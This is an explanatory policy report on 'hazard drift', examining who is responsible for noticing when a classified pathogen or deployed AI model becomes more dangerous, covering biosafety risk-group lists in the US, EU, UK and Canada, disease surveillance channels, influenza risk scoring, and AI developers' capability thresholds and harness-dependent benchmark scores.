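# Who must notice when a classified pathogen or a deployed AI model becomes more dangerous

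## How hazard rises from outside, and what a duty to detect it includes

A hazard rating is a judgement of how dangerous something is, based on the evidence available at the time. Biosafety experts rate pathogens (viruses, bacteria and other agents that cause disease) so that laboratories know what precautions to take. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, rate their models by how much they could help someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and choose safeguards to match.

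The rating then stands until somebody revises it, even if the danger rises in the meantime. A virus may adapt to a new animal host. An AI model that failed a test of hacking skill at its release may pass the same test two years later because programmers have written better tools for it. Hazard drift is a rise in the danger of an already classified pathogen or model that its holder did not cause. The holder is the laboratory that keeps the pathogen or the developer that offers the model. Because the holder did not cause the change, it has no obvious reason to reassess the danger, and it may be unclear whether anyone else has to.

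### Risk groups and biosafety levels

A risk group is a category, usually numbered from 1 to 4, for how dangerous a pathogen is to individuals and the community. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Canadian Biosafety Guideline Pathogen Risk Assessment* (2018) gives an example for each. Group 1 includes commensal bacteria, which live on or in the body and seldom do harm. Disease-causing *E. coli* belongs in Group 2, the anthrax bacterium in Group 3 and Ebola virus in Group 4. Groups 1 to 3 carry a low risk to the community but differ in their risk to the individual. Group 4 carries a high risk to both.

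Assessors give the most weight to how likely the agent is to cause serious disease. They also consider how easily it spreads, whether vaccines and treatments exist, and what it would do to animal populations. Whether a vaccine exists depends on medicine, and its uptake depends on the population, so the agency is not quite right to describe risk groups as resting on a pathogen's inherent characteristics. The US National Institutes of Health definitions, which appear in Tulane University's *Classification of Human Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard*, also depend partly on medicine. Agents in Groups 3 and 4 both cause serious or lethal disease, but prevention or treatment "may be available" for Group 3 and is "not usually available" for Group 4. If the only good drug against a Group 3 agent stopped working, the agent would fit the Group 4 description better, even though it spread no more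 easily.

The Canadian guideline includes a calculation for polio that shows how thin the margin can be. The share of people who need vaccination to stop a disease from spreading is

V = (1 − 1/R₀) / E

where R₀ is the number of people whom one case infects when nobody has immunity, and E is the vaccine's effectiveness against transmission. With R₀ at 7, the top of the estimated range, and E at 0.95, the answer is 90%. In 2013, 91% of Canadian children of the relevant age had received the recommended four doses, so Canada cleared the bar by one percentage point. A fall in coverage to 89% would have put it below. So would a fall in effectiveness to 0.90, which lifts the bar to about 95%. In neither case does the virus change at all. The agency itself warns that waning immunity may call for a fresh look at this factor from time to time.

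Ratings can also fall because of outside changes. Assessors first put the 2009 H1N1 influenza virus in Group 3 because it spread fast and tended to make younger people more severely ill. They moved it to Group 2 once the strain had become established in the population and seasonal vaccines covered it.

A biosafety level, which Canada calls a containment level, is the set of precautions under which a laboratory handles a pathogen. It is related to the pathogen's risk group but does not follow from it automatically. HIV is in Group 3 because it causes fatal disease, yet Canadian laboratories may handle it at Level 2. It does not travel through the air, and the most likely accident is a needle-stick, which the extra engineering of a Level 3 laboratory would not prevent. During an outbreak, the agency may also let laboratories do diagnostic work on a Group 3 pathogen at Level 2, under added conditions,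 without changing its risk group. A pathogen's risk group and the precautions for handling it can therefore change independently.

### Capability thresholds for AI models

AI developers mostly write their own scales and apply them to their own products. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer commits to applying stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model could significantly increase the risk of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage) by an existing route. A Critical model could open an unprecedented route to such harm. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the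 tools of 2021 did. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires safeguards during development.

Anthropic's earlier scheme looked more like biosafety levels. The 2025 text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since superseded, allowed a model far enough below the thresholds to run under the ASL-2 standard, but required the stricter ASL-3 safeguards before a model that had crossed a threshold could run.

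These ratings also reflect the evidence available on a given date. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that Astra met the threshold. "With the right tools and access", the model could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The condition about tools matters for hazard drift because the right tools may not exist yet when the model is tested.

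A model can also end up in a different category because its developer changed the scale. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced in August it was rewriting the framework. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy since September 2023, and the latest, from May 2026, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

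Most upward ratings in AI come from new models, and a new model is itself a reason to test. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model for vetted security researchers, Critical, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been rated High. Better tools around an old model don't automatically prompt a test. OpenAI's framework gives examples of what calls for assessment, and all of them start with something OpenAI does: new frontier models, more capable agents, significant changes in how it deploys an existing model, and updates with unexpected gains.

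### What changes outside

A pathogen can become more dangerous because of changes in animals, people or medicine. A virus that replicates fast and varies a lot has more chances to infect new species, and one of its variants may then spread better in people. A mosquito or tick that carries a disease may settle in a region that had none. Immunity in a population falls when fewer people are vaccinated, or when a disease disappears and later generations are never exposed to it. That lack of exposure made the H2N2 influenza virus in laboratory test kits so alarming in 2005. Drug resistance takes away treatments that the original rating relied on. Some of these changes affect only the circulating pathogen, but loss of immunity also makes frozen stocks more dangerous.

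An AI model is closer to the frozen stock. Its weights, the numbers fixed by training, do not mutate, but people can get more out of them over time. Programmers write better scaffolding, the software that gives a model memory, tools and repeated attempts, and users find better prompts. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of substantially underestimating the model's abilities was low. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, can add or sharpen abilities. As computing gets cheaper, more people can afford to do all of this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study of twelve developers' published policies, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) credit Meta with acknowledging that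 lack of money may become less of a barrier to misuse. OpenAI treats any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on a model's abilities.

### One model, two scores

A benchmark result from September 2026 illustrates how much a model's surroundings can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports two sets of scores for the same model. Each set used a different harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning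 from one request to the next and compress long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best scores under each harness, but they come from different effort settings. The gap between the harnesses is about 36 points when both use max effort and about 80 points at low effort. With the adapter, the effort setting hardly affects the score. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000, than the 62.7% run, at $26,000.

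GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had shown the same sensitivity in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's scores.

The two Astra scores show that a capability score measures a model together with its software. They do not show a rise over time, because both were public on the same day, 3 September 2026, when Buntz (2026) reported them together in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. Nor do they measure danger, since the games have closed goals and fixed mechanics and involve no weapon or break-in. Strictly, the difference between the scores is not hazard drift either, because OpenAI, the holder, designed the features that produced it. But if someone had invented the adapter a year after Astra's release, a tester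 with only the Standard harness would have reported 62.7% in good faith, and that score would have been badly out of date twelve months later. Puzzle games cannot settle whether tests of hacking or biology are as sensitive to the software around a model.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can also mislead anyone who monitors models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that the outlet's own launch coverage had set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol without mentioning that the figures came from different harnesses. A monitor who does the same will see a jump that is partly an artefact. Always using the same harness avoids this error, but the monitor will then miss a real jump that a new harness makes possible.

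### From signal to warning in five steps

Detecting hazard drift requires looking for the change, reporting it to someone who can assess it, judging whether the hazard has risen, changing the rating, and telling those who hold the pathogen or model. If any step fails, the old precautions stay in place.

For pathogens, detection relies mainly on surveillance, the routine collection of data on disease and circulating pathogens in people or animals. For AI, it means retesting old models, following reports of misuse and watching for new tools. Developers have committed in writing to little of this monitoring. Stelling and colleagues scored ten of the twelve developers at 10% or below for monitoring changes in outside risk, such as a model's abilities becoming easier to draw out. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%. The scores measure written commitments in 2025, so a company may do more than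 it has promised, and some have since revised their policies.

Reporting can fail because nobody is assigned to do it. In its guideline, the Public Health Agency of Canada asks for reports of emerging pathogens and gives an email address, but it does not specify who should send them. The request also covers only pathogens that the Canadian authorities have not yet assessed, so it excludes a listed pathogen that has become more dangerous.

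Judging means reassessing the hazard, which is rarely mechanical. The Canadian agency acknowledges that experts can interpret the same data differently. It also says assessors must always assign a risk group, even with almost no information, so some ratings begin as guesses based on related organisms and need revisiting sooner than others. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides.

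Changing the rating is a separate step because the person who reaches the new judgement often has no authority over the official list. Telling the holders is another. The Canadian agency publishes its biosafety directives and advisories on a government website, where laboratories have to look for them. An AI developer can write to its customers, but it may not know who has downloaded an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy.

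### Duty, commitment and opportunity

At each of these steps, someone may be legally required to act, may have promised to act, or may simply be able to act.

A legal duty exists where a law or regulation specifies who must act and an authority can enforce it. Laboratories under the Public Health Agency of Canada need official approval before they move work with a pathogen to a lower containment level. The guideline has no matching procedure for a laboratory whose pathogen has become more dangerous. It does state that an assessment "must be reviewed and updated" when the pathogen or the community has changed, when a new vector appears or when a disease becomes rare or eradicated. But the guideline sets no interval for review and describes itself as guidance that readers should not interpret as requirements, so the word "must" does not by itself create a legal duty.

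A company that makes a voluntary commitment can also change it. Anthropic (2026) called its policy a "voluntary framework" when it released version 3.0. Two years earlier, the company had finished a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. That may well have been sensible, but a laboratory could not extend a deadline set by regulation. Voluntary commitments also vary considerably in what they require. Microsoft has promised, as Stelling and colleagues note, to re-evaluate models at least every six months to account for better fine-tuning and tools, whereas OpenAI reassesses its evaluations "as needed".

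The law can sometimes enforce a developer's own promises. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. Such a law gives specific promises some force, but much less to a promise to act "as needed", which is hard to breach. The EU's AI Act goes further by setting legal triggers for reassessment.

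An opportunity to notice is weaker than either. A veterinarian who sees an odd infection, a security researcher who gets an old model to do something new, and a foundation that runs puzzle games are all well placed to notice hazard drift, but in many cases nobody could fault them for not looking. If they do report something, the person who receives the report may have a duty to assess it, provided a law or a promise obliges that person to assess such reports. Otherwise, the rating may stay the same even if the finding is correct and public.

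## Who can change a pathogen's classification

Only a list-keeper, a body with authority over an official classification, can change a pathogen's official rating. Laboratories in North America and Europe work mainly from six lists, four of which assign risk groups. The fifth, a manual issued by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), recommends biosafety levels. The sixth, the US select agent list, covers pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat, especially as weapons.

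| List | Who decides | What calls for a review or change | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US select agent list | Departments of Health and Agriculture | A review at least every two years | Law |
| Appendix B of the NIH Guidelines | NIH | No legal deadline | Condition of NIH funding |
| CDC/NIH biosafety manual | CDC and NIH | No legal deadline | Advice |
| EU list (Annex III) | European Commission | New knowledge, with no deadline | Law, through member states |
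| UK Approved List | Health and Safety Executive | No legal deadline | Law |
| Canada's registry | Minister of Health, who may delegate | The Minister's opinion that a risk group is wrong | Law |

None of the rules behind these lists expressly requires anyone to search for new evidence. They require a review by a certain date, or a correction once someone in authority believes an entry is wrong, and otherwise leave the timing open.

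### The US select agent list

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) decides which agents belong on the select agent list as threats to people, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) decides which belong there as threats to animals and plants. Some agents concern both departments. CDC does this work for HHS, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) does it for USDA. Laboratories generally have to register to keep a select agent, and they face tighter security rules for Tier 1 agents, which carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse.

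By law, HHS must consider an agent's effect on health, how contagious it is, how well drugs and vaccines work against it, and anything else the Secretary thinks appropriate. The HHS final rule in the Federal Register (2024) breaks these criteria down into items such as the death rate, stability in the air, the strain on health care and whether people already have immunity. Most changes outside the pathogen that make it more dangerous would fall under one of these items, so if CDC overlooks such a change, narrow criteria are unlikely to be the reason.

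USDA's criteria differ slightly. Since 2018 it has also had to consider whether listing an agent would hold back research on the disease, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off. It also gives a lot of weight to terrorism. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024), USDA's final rule, removed African horse sickness virus over the objection of one commenter, who pointed out that the disease kills many of the animals it infects, that insects able to carry it already live in the United States, and that no vaccine is available there. APHIS accepted that the disease is life-threatening but replied that the virus would be hard to spread on purpose and that vaccines exist abroad. A pathogen could therefore become much more dangerous in nature and still not qualify for this list.

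### A two-year review that took almost five

Both departments must review and republish the list at least every two years. The most recent completed review went as follows.

| Date | Step | Months since first notice |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March 2020 | CDC and APHIS ask the public for comments | 0 |
| 12 June to 11 December 2020 | A federal advisory committee meets seven times for CDC | 3 to 9 |
| 30 January 2024 | Both agencies publish proposed rules | 46 |
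| 1 April 2024 | Comment period ends | 48 |
| 17 December 2024 | Both agencies publish final rules | 57 |
| 16 January 2025 | Changes take effect | 58 |

The longest gap was the more than three years between the committee's last meeting and the proposed rules. The covid-19 pandemic probably caused part of this delay. *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024), a summary from the Federal Select Agent Program, which CDC and APHIS run together, calls the whole exercise a "multi-year process".

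APHIS nevertheless says that the review was "initiated within 2 years of the completion of the previous biennial review". That may be true. The previous HHS rule on the list dates from January 2017. If the earlier review ended then at both departments, the new one must have begun by January 2019 for the claim to hold, about fourteen months before the public heard of it. But APHIS also describes the law as requiring the department to review *and republish* the list every two years. Republishing comes at the end of a review, so starting on time meets only part of the requirement.

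If the deadline applies only to starting a review, an agency could wait almost two years after one review and spend nearly five on the next. Laboratories would then go close to seven years between corrected lists, even though the agency had met every deadline.

The agencies don't have to wait for the regular review, because the law also lets them revise the list as necessary. CDC did so during a regular review. On 17 November 2021 it added laboratory-made hybrids of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes covid-19, that carry virulence genes from the virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak. The final rule explaining the decision followed in March 2023, so CDC can evidently list something before finishing the paperwork. The case shows that the same fast route would be open for a pathogen that had changed on its own, though it isn't an example of one, because these hybrids result from deliberate manipulation.

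### Who writes in, and what they ask for

The review mostly loosened the rules. The five agents removed were African horse sickness virus, a plant pathogen, and three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people. CDC also raised the amount of one toxin that a laboratory may hold without regulation, from 100 to 200 milligrams.

Nipah virus was the only agent that CDC moved up, placing it in Tier 1. CDC cited its death rate of 40 to 100 percent, its spread between people and the lasting neurological damage it causes. Nine of the ten commenters opposed the change, but CDC overruled them. The two studies CDC cited date from 2007 and 2008, so the move looks more like a late judgement on long-known facts than a response to the virus recently becoming more dangerous.

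Public comments tend to favour removing pathogens from the list because a listing costs researchers and farmers money. CDC received 335 comments on its 2020 notice, and 325 favoured removing at least one species of *Brucella*. According to CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), 286 of them wanted *B. abortus* removed to allow work on livestock vaccines, tests and disease management. Their case was reasonable, since the disease is treatable and rarely kills people. But a pathogen with too low a rating harms nobody until an accident happens, and no comparable group has a reason to write in about it.

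CDC invited suggestions for additions, and one commenter asked about H2N2 influenza, the subtype that caused the 1957 pandemic. The commenter cited published work in which a US government laboratory concluded that the 1957 strain would most likely cause a pandemic again. CDC replied that it considers changes carefully, using specific criteria and expert advice, and that it would make no change for now. In its reply, CDC didn't say how H2N2 rates on immunity, which is one of its criteria.

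Three other commenters wanted CDC to remove clade I of the mpox virus, the more tightly regulated of its two main variants. CDC said it would need more data and would consider data from current outbreaks at the next review. The evidence may arrive at any time, but nobody has a fixed duty to act on it before the review.

CDC sometimes keeps a rating it agrees is wrong. It accepted that the bacteria that make botulinum toxin do not meet the standard for Tier 1, but left them there because the toxin itself would stay in Tier 1 and different rules for the two would confuse laboratories and inspectors. Leaving a rating too high for the sake of convenience does little harm to safety, but the same reasoning could delay an increase.

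### NIH's risk groups and the CDC/NIH manual

Appendix B of the NIH Guidelines assigns pathogens to risk groups for research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. NIH decides what goes into the appendix, based on a pathogen's ability to cause disease in people and the treatments available. Institutions that take NIH money for such research have to follow the Guidelines, even though the Guidelines aren't a statute.

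Earlier editions of the appendix assigned a committee of the American Society for Microbiology to review it every year and take proposed changes to the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts. NIH (2019) then ended the panel's role in biosafety. Tulane University's copy of the appendix describes it as a "resource document" that reflects current knowledge and covers the more common agents. The appendix does not account for mutated strains, so it is less useful for a pathogen that has become more dangerous by mutating.

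The CDC/NIH manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, recommends a biosafety level for work with each pathogen it describes. The manual is advisory, and new editions appear irregularly. The fifth came out in 2009 and the sixth in 2020, though CDC can issue separate guidance between editions. A change to the select agent list doesn't alter the manual's recommendations. APHIS confirmed that laboratories should still handle the delisted *Brucella* species at Level 3.

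In practice, NIH often follows CDC. *2024 Changes to the NIH Guidelines* (2024), a summary from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, reports that NIH moved West Nile virus and St. Louis encephalitis virus to Risk Group 2 for consistency with the manual. NIH also followed CDC twice on SARS-CoV-2, according to Virginia Tech's *Updated Guidance Regarding Risk Group of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). In May 2020, CDC issued interim guidance for handling covid-19 specimens at Biosafety Level 3, and NIH then told laboratories to treat the virus as a Risk Group 3 agent. When CDC lowered its recommendation to a minimum of Biosafety Level 2, NIH withdrew its interim classification on 20 December 2024 and put the virus in Risk Group 2.

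In both cases NIH adopted CDC's assessment. Consistent advice is easier for laboratories to follow, but the second list then offered little protection against a mistake in the first. NIH also set the risk group for SARS-CoV-2 to match precautions that CDC had already recommended. One would expect the risk group to come first, as it does in NIH (2024), which requires laboratories to begin their own assessments with the agent's risk group.

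When NIH withdrew the interim classification, SARS-CoV-2 fell back into a general entry that puts all coronaviruses in Group 2 except the original SARS virus and the MERS virus. A newly discovered coronavirus would also start in Group 2, and someone at NIH would have to act to move it to a higher group.

### US changes in 2026

NIH is now replacing the Guidelines. In August 2026 it published a draft policy that, according to NIH's *Request for Comment*, would cover all biohazards, reduce administrative requirements for low-risk research and strengthen each institution's biosafety committee. The draft would also move the risk groups into supplementary materials. NIH might find them easier to revise there, but the move would not require it to revise them. Comments are due by 19 October 2026 (NIH, *Draft Policy Table of Changes*, 2026), and NIH (2026) plans to publish the final policy this autumn.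 Until then, Appendix B still applies.

A separate federal policy, dated 20 July 2026, restricts research that could make pathogens more dangerous. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), it replaces an approach based mainly on lists with one based on what an experiment might produce, whatever the organism. Institutions with federal funding for life sciences must check both ongoing and new projects. That could prompt someone to reassess a pathogen their institution already holds, but they have to consider only what their own research might do to it, not what has changed outside the lab.

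### The EU and UK lists

Annex III of Directive 2000/54/EC, an EU law on protecting workers from biological agents, sorts pathogens into Groups 2 to 4 based on the severity of the disease, the danger to workers, the likelihood of spread to the community and whether prevention or treatment exists. The European Commission can amend the annex, with help from national experts and an advisory committee on safety at work. *Commission Directive (EU) 2019/1833* (2019) introduced the current version, which bases the classifications on the effects on healthy workers. Employers have to consider separately any extra risk to workers such as those who are pregnant or have compromised immunity.

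The annex includes a promise to update the list "as soon as it no longer reflects the latest state of knowledge". This is stricter than any fixed interval, but it doesn't name anyone who must find out whether knowledge has changed. The last full update was also slow. The advisory committee recommended amending the directive in December 2017 and proposed specific changes on 31 May 2018. The Commission adopted the new list on 24 October 2019, and member states had until 20 November 2021 to bring their laws into line, almost three and a half years after the specific proposals.

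The Commission can act faster in an emergency. In June 2020 it added SARS-CoV-2 to Group 3 and gave member states until that November to comply.

A note in Annex III requires member states to put any virus that has been isolated in humans but not yet assessed in at least Group 2, unless they have proof that it is unlikely to cause disease. A new virus therefore has a minimum rating before the Commission classifies it. Another note allows laboratories to relax containment for a strain that has lost its known virulence genes, if their own assessment supports this. The annex has no matching note for a strain that has gained virulence, so any stricter precautions must come from the employer or national authorities until the Commission amends the list.

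In Great Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, publishes the Approved List of biological agents. The Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, a group of outside experts, advises HSE. The list's four hazard groups follow much the same criteria as the EU's. The law lets HSE revise the list but doesn't set how often. Since leaving the EU, Britain no longer has to copy changes to Annex III. An employer who works with an unlisted agent must classify it provisionally, using what they can reasonably be expected to know about it.

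### Canada's registry

Canada changed its system on 26 March 2026. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *New Amendments to the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2026) describes the change as the first major update to the Act since 2015. Previously, the law listed pathogens in schedules, one for each of Risk Groups 2 to 4. The Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2009), as first passed, stated that the Minister of Health "may" add or delete an entry by regulation after consulting an advisory committee. Moving a pathogen up a group meant deleting it from one schedule and adding it to another.

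A public registry has replaced those schedules. Under the Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2026), the Minister must update the registry and must move a pathogen to a different risk group if the Minister believes it belongs there. The Minister can delegate these duties to staff at the Public Health Agency of Canada. Changes to the registry skip the examination, registration and formal publication that regulations usually require. The Agency's *Amendments to the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2026) calls the old schedules "outdated" and presents the registry as a source of current information.

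Of the six systems, Canada's Act sets out the clearest duty to correct a risk group. But the duty starts only once the Minister or a delegate has formed an opinion, and the Act doesn't require them to look for evidence that would change it. The advisory committee must now give advice on the registry "on a periodic basis" and publish it, but the Government of Canada has not specified how often. The Minister no longer has to consult the committee before each change, which removes a source of delay but also a guaranteed outside check.

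Anyone who can no longer lawfully possess a pathogen because of a registry update has 30 days to dispose of it, transfer it to an authorised facility or obtain the right licence. Licences may specify the risk groups they cover, so moving a pathogen from Group 2 to Group 3 could immediately put a laboratory in this position. For a listed pathogen, a court can convict someone under the Act only if the registry was reasonably accessible to them and showed the pathogen's risk group at the time. This is fair to laboratories, but it also makes the registry's accuracy important.

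The legal definitions could also make some pathogens hard to classify. A Group 3 pathogen that became untreatable would move closer to Group 4, but the Government of Canada's current definition also describes Group 4 pathogens as having a high risk of spread. A pathogen that resisted every drug but still spread poorly would fit neither group, so whoever classified it would have to decide whether treatment or spread mattered more.

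The process is more clearly defined for pathogens that nobody has classified. In its *Pathogen Risk Assessment Guideline*, the Public Health Agency of Canada asks laboratories to assess any pathogen missing from its database and send in the result, so that the agency can confirm a risk group and add the pathogen.

### What is left to each laboratory

Laboratories also have to make their own assessments. The World Health Organization (WHO) built the fourth edition of its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* (2020) around this duty, while earlier editions relied more heavily on risk groups and biosafety levels. Under the fourth edition, a laboratory gathers information about the pathogen and the planned work, evaluates the risks, and chooses and applies controls. It later reviews whether those controls still suit the work, including when new information about the pathogen emerges. The manual is guidance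 and binds a laboratory only where national law or a funder adopts it.

Article 3 of Directive 2000/54/EC requires EU employers to assess the risk from biological agents at work and to renew the assessment regularly. They must also renew it when conditions change in a way that may affect workers' exposure. A laboratory that starts growing larger volumes of a virus clearly has to reassess the risk. It is much less clear that the laboratory has to reassess when the virus becomes resistant to treatment somewhere else, because exposure in the laboratory stays the same. The employer might notice the resistance at a regular renewal, but the directive doesn't define "regularly".

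British law is better on this point because it requires employers to review an assessment regularly, and immediately if they have reason to suspect that it is no longer valid. This covers changes in the pathogen as well as changes in the work. The immediate review still depends on the employer hearing about the change.

There are good reasons to leave much of the risk assessment to laboratories. A pathogen's danger depends partly on how people use it, and a single rating cannot distinguish a hospital testing a few swabs from a research group growing large cultures. The laboratory knows its staff, its equipment and its recent accidents. It can also change its precautions in a day, whereas the last full update of Annex III took years to reach national law. NIH also justifies its reforms by saying that institutions could direct their resources to the riskiest work. One commenter on the select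 agent rule argued that lists can no longer keep up with unknown, engineered and naturally occurring threats. CDC replied that the law requires it to maintain a list.

But a single laboratory has little information about events elsewhere. It can notice that a culture behaves strangely or that a worker has fallen ill. It has no surveillance network to detect that a virus has begun to spread between mammals on another continent, and it cannot measure immunity in the population. A national agency can use surveillance data, immunity measurements and, for influenza, formal risk scoring. Smaller laboratories may not have anyone with time to follow the research on every pathogen they store. A laboratory also pays for stricter precautions, which gives it a reason to decide that ambiguous evidence does not require them.

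Local judgement therefore works well for choosing precautions against a known hazard but poorly for discovering that the hazard has risen. It also depends on the official classification. EU employers have to take that classification into account in their assessments, and US laboratories that follow the NIH Guidelines start from Appendix B. If the official group is out of date, a laboratory can review its work on time and in good faith and still start from the wrong hazard level.

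## How disease surveillance reaches the people who set laboratory rules

List-keepers and laboratories depend on surveillance to learn that a pathogen has changed in the outside world. Reports of human illness go through health departments and reports of animal illness go through agriculture departments, under separate laws. Influenza reports take both routes because the virus moves between birds, other animals and people. Unlike most pathogens, influenza also has a formal method for scoring how dangerous a new strain could become.

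### From a sick patient to WHO

In the United States, a clinician who suspects an unusual flu takes a swab and contacts the local health department. A public-health laboratory tests the swab for subtypes such as H5N1, a bird flu, and sends any positive sample to CDC for confirmation. State law requires doctors and laboratories to report such cases, and each state sets its own deadlines. According to CDC's *Risk to People in the United States from Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza*, state and local officials investigate every identified H5N1 case and report it to CDC. States report these cases by agreement among themselves, because no federal statute requires them to.

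The International Health Regulations, a treaty that WHO administers, require a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may become an international emergency. Governments must always report four diseases, even when the case is mild: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS, and human influenza caused by a new subtype. Under the Regulations, each country's contact office should also inform other government departments, but the treaty doesn't name the ones that keep pathogen lists.

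The 24-hour deadline covers only the last part of the delay. WHO's *Avian Influenza A(H5N5)* (2025) describes the first known human case of another bird flu, in Washington State. The patient fell ill in the week ending 25 October 2025, and WHO was notified on 15 November, 21 to 27 days after the first symptoms. CDC identified the exact subtype five days later. This could have happened without anyone breaking the rule, because the 24 hours start only once officials have a test result to assess.

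Doctors and laboratories must report a positive result, but workers do not have to provide a sample, so some cases are never reported. In May 2024, Michigan health officials investigated two indoor cats with H5N1 whose owners worked on or around dairy farms. Both owners declined a test, according to *Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza A(H5N1) Virus Infection of Indoor Domestic Cats*, although one reported having raw milk splashed in the face and eyes.

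WHO also runs the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System, a network of national laboratories that collect flu viruses and send a selection to a few specialised centres. The centres compare new strains with existing vaccines, and WHO uses the results to recommend which strains manufacturers should put in the next vaccines. Vaccine planners can therefore learn quickly of a worrying change in a virus. The network has no comparable channel to the people who assign risk groups, a job WHO leaves to national authorities.

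### From a sick animal to WOAH

Reporting starts when a farmer notices sick animals and calls a veterinarian. The veterinarian sends samples to a diagnostic laboratory, which forwards suspicious results to the National Veterinary Services Laboratories, part of USDA. If the federal laboratory confirms a serious disease, USDA reports it to the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), WHO's counterpart for animal diseases.

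| Who must report | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| US doctor or laboratory | Human infection with a new flu virus | State or local health department | Set by state law |
| National government | Human flu caused by a new subtype | WHO | 24 hours after assessment |
| Federally accredited US veterinarian | Suspected disease that is foreign to the country or under a federal control programme | State and federal animal-health officials | Immediately |
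| US laboratory (since April 2024) | Influenza A in livestock | USDA | When it gets a positive result |
| National veterinary authority | Listed disease in a new strain, an unusual host or a more virulent form | WOAH | 24 hours after confirmation |

The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) has the rule that comes closest to a duty to report that a pathogen has become more dangerous. Members must report when a known pathogen becomes more virulent or infects a new species, but only for diseases on WOAH's list. WOAH also has little power to punish members that report late.

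US veterinarians have a duty to report only when they suspect a particular kind of disease, so an illness that nobody can name may not qualify. EU law deals with this by requiring farmers to tell a veterinarian about a significant, unexplained drop in production, such as a sudden fall in milk yield.

### How CDC scores an influenza virus

The CDC uses the Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT) to evaluate flu viruses that circulate in animals but not in people. Each virus gets an emergence score for the risk that it will start to spread continuously among people, and an impact score for how much harm it would do if that happened.

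Experts score the virus against ten criteria. Four concern the virus itself: its genetic make-up, its ability to bind to human cells, its spread between laboratory animals (usually ferrets), and its response to antiviral drugs. Three concern people: how many are already immune, how severe the disease is, and how closely the virus resembles the strains in existing vaccines. The other three cover known human infections, the range of animals infected, and how widely the virus has spread among animals worldwide.

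Each expert uses written definitions to score only the criteria in their own field, from 1 (lowest risk) to 10 (highest). For antiviral drugs, a virus scores 1 to 3 if it shows no meaningful resistance and 8 to 10 if it resists at least one drug in the main class of flu antivirals. CDC averages the experts' scores for each criterion.

The weights come from a ranking. Trock, Burke and Cox (2015), in *Development of Framework for Assessing Influenza Virus Pandemic Risk*, describe how a panel of specialists put the criteria in order of importance, once for each question. The ranks then determine the weights through a standard formula. With K criteria, the one in place k gets

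w(k) = (1/K) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/K)

With ten criteria, the first gets a weight of 0.2929, the second 0.1929 and the last 0.0100. The 2015 paper gives the last weight as 0.001, which looks like an error, since the formula and CDC's later reports both give 0.0100. The top four criteria make up about 74% of the total. Experts do not have to say how much more one criterion matters than another, but the gaps between the weights therefore come from the formula and not from evidence about flu.

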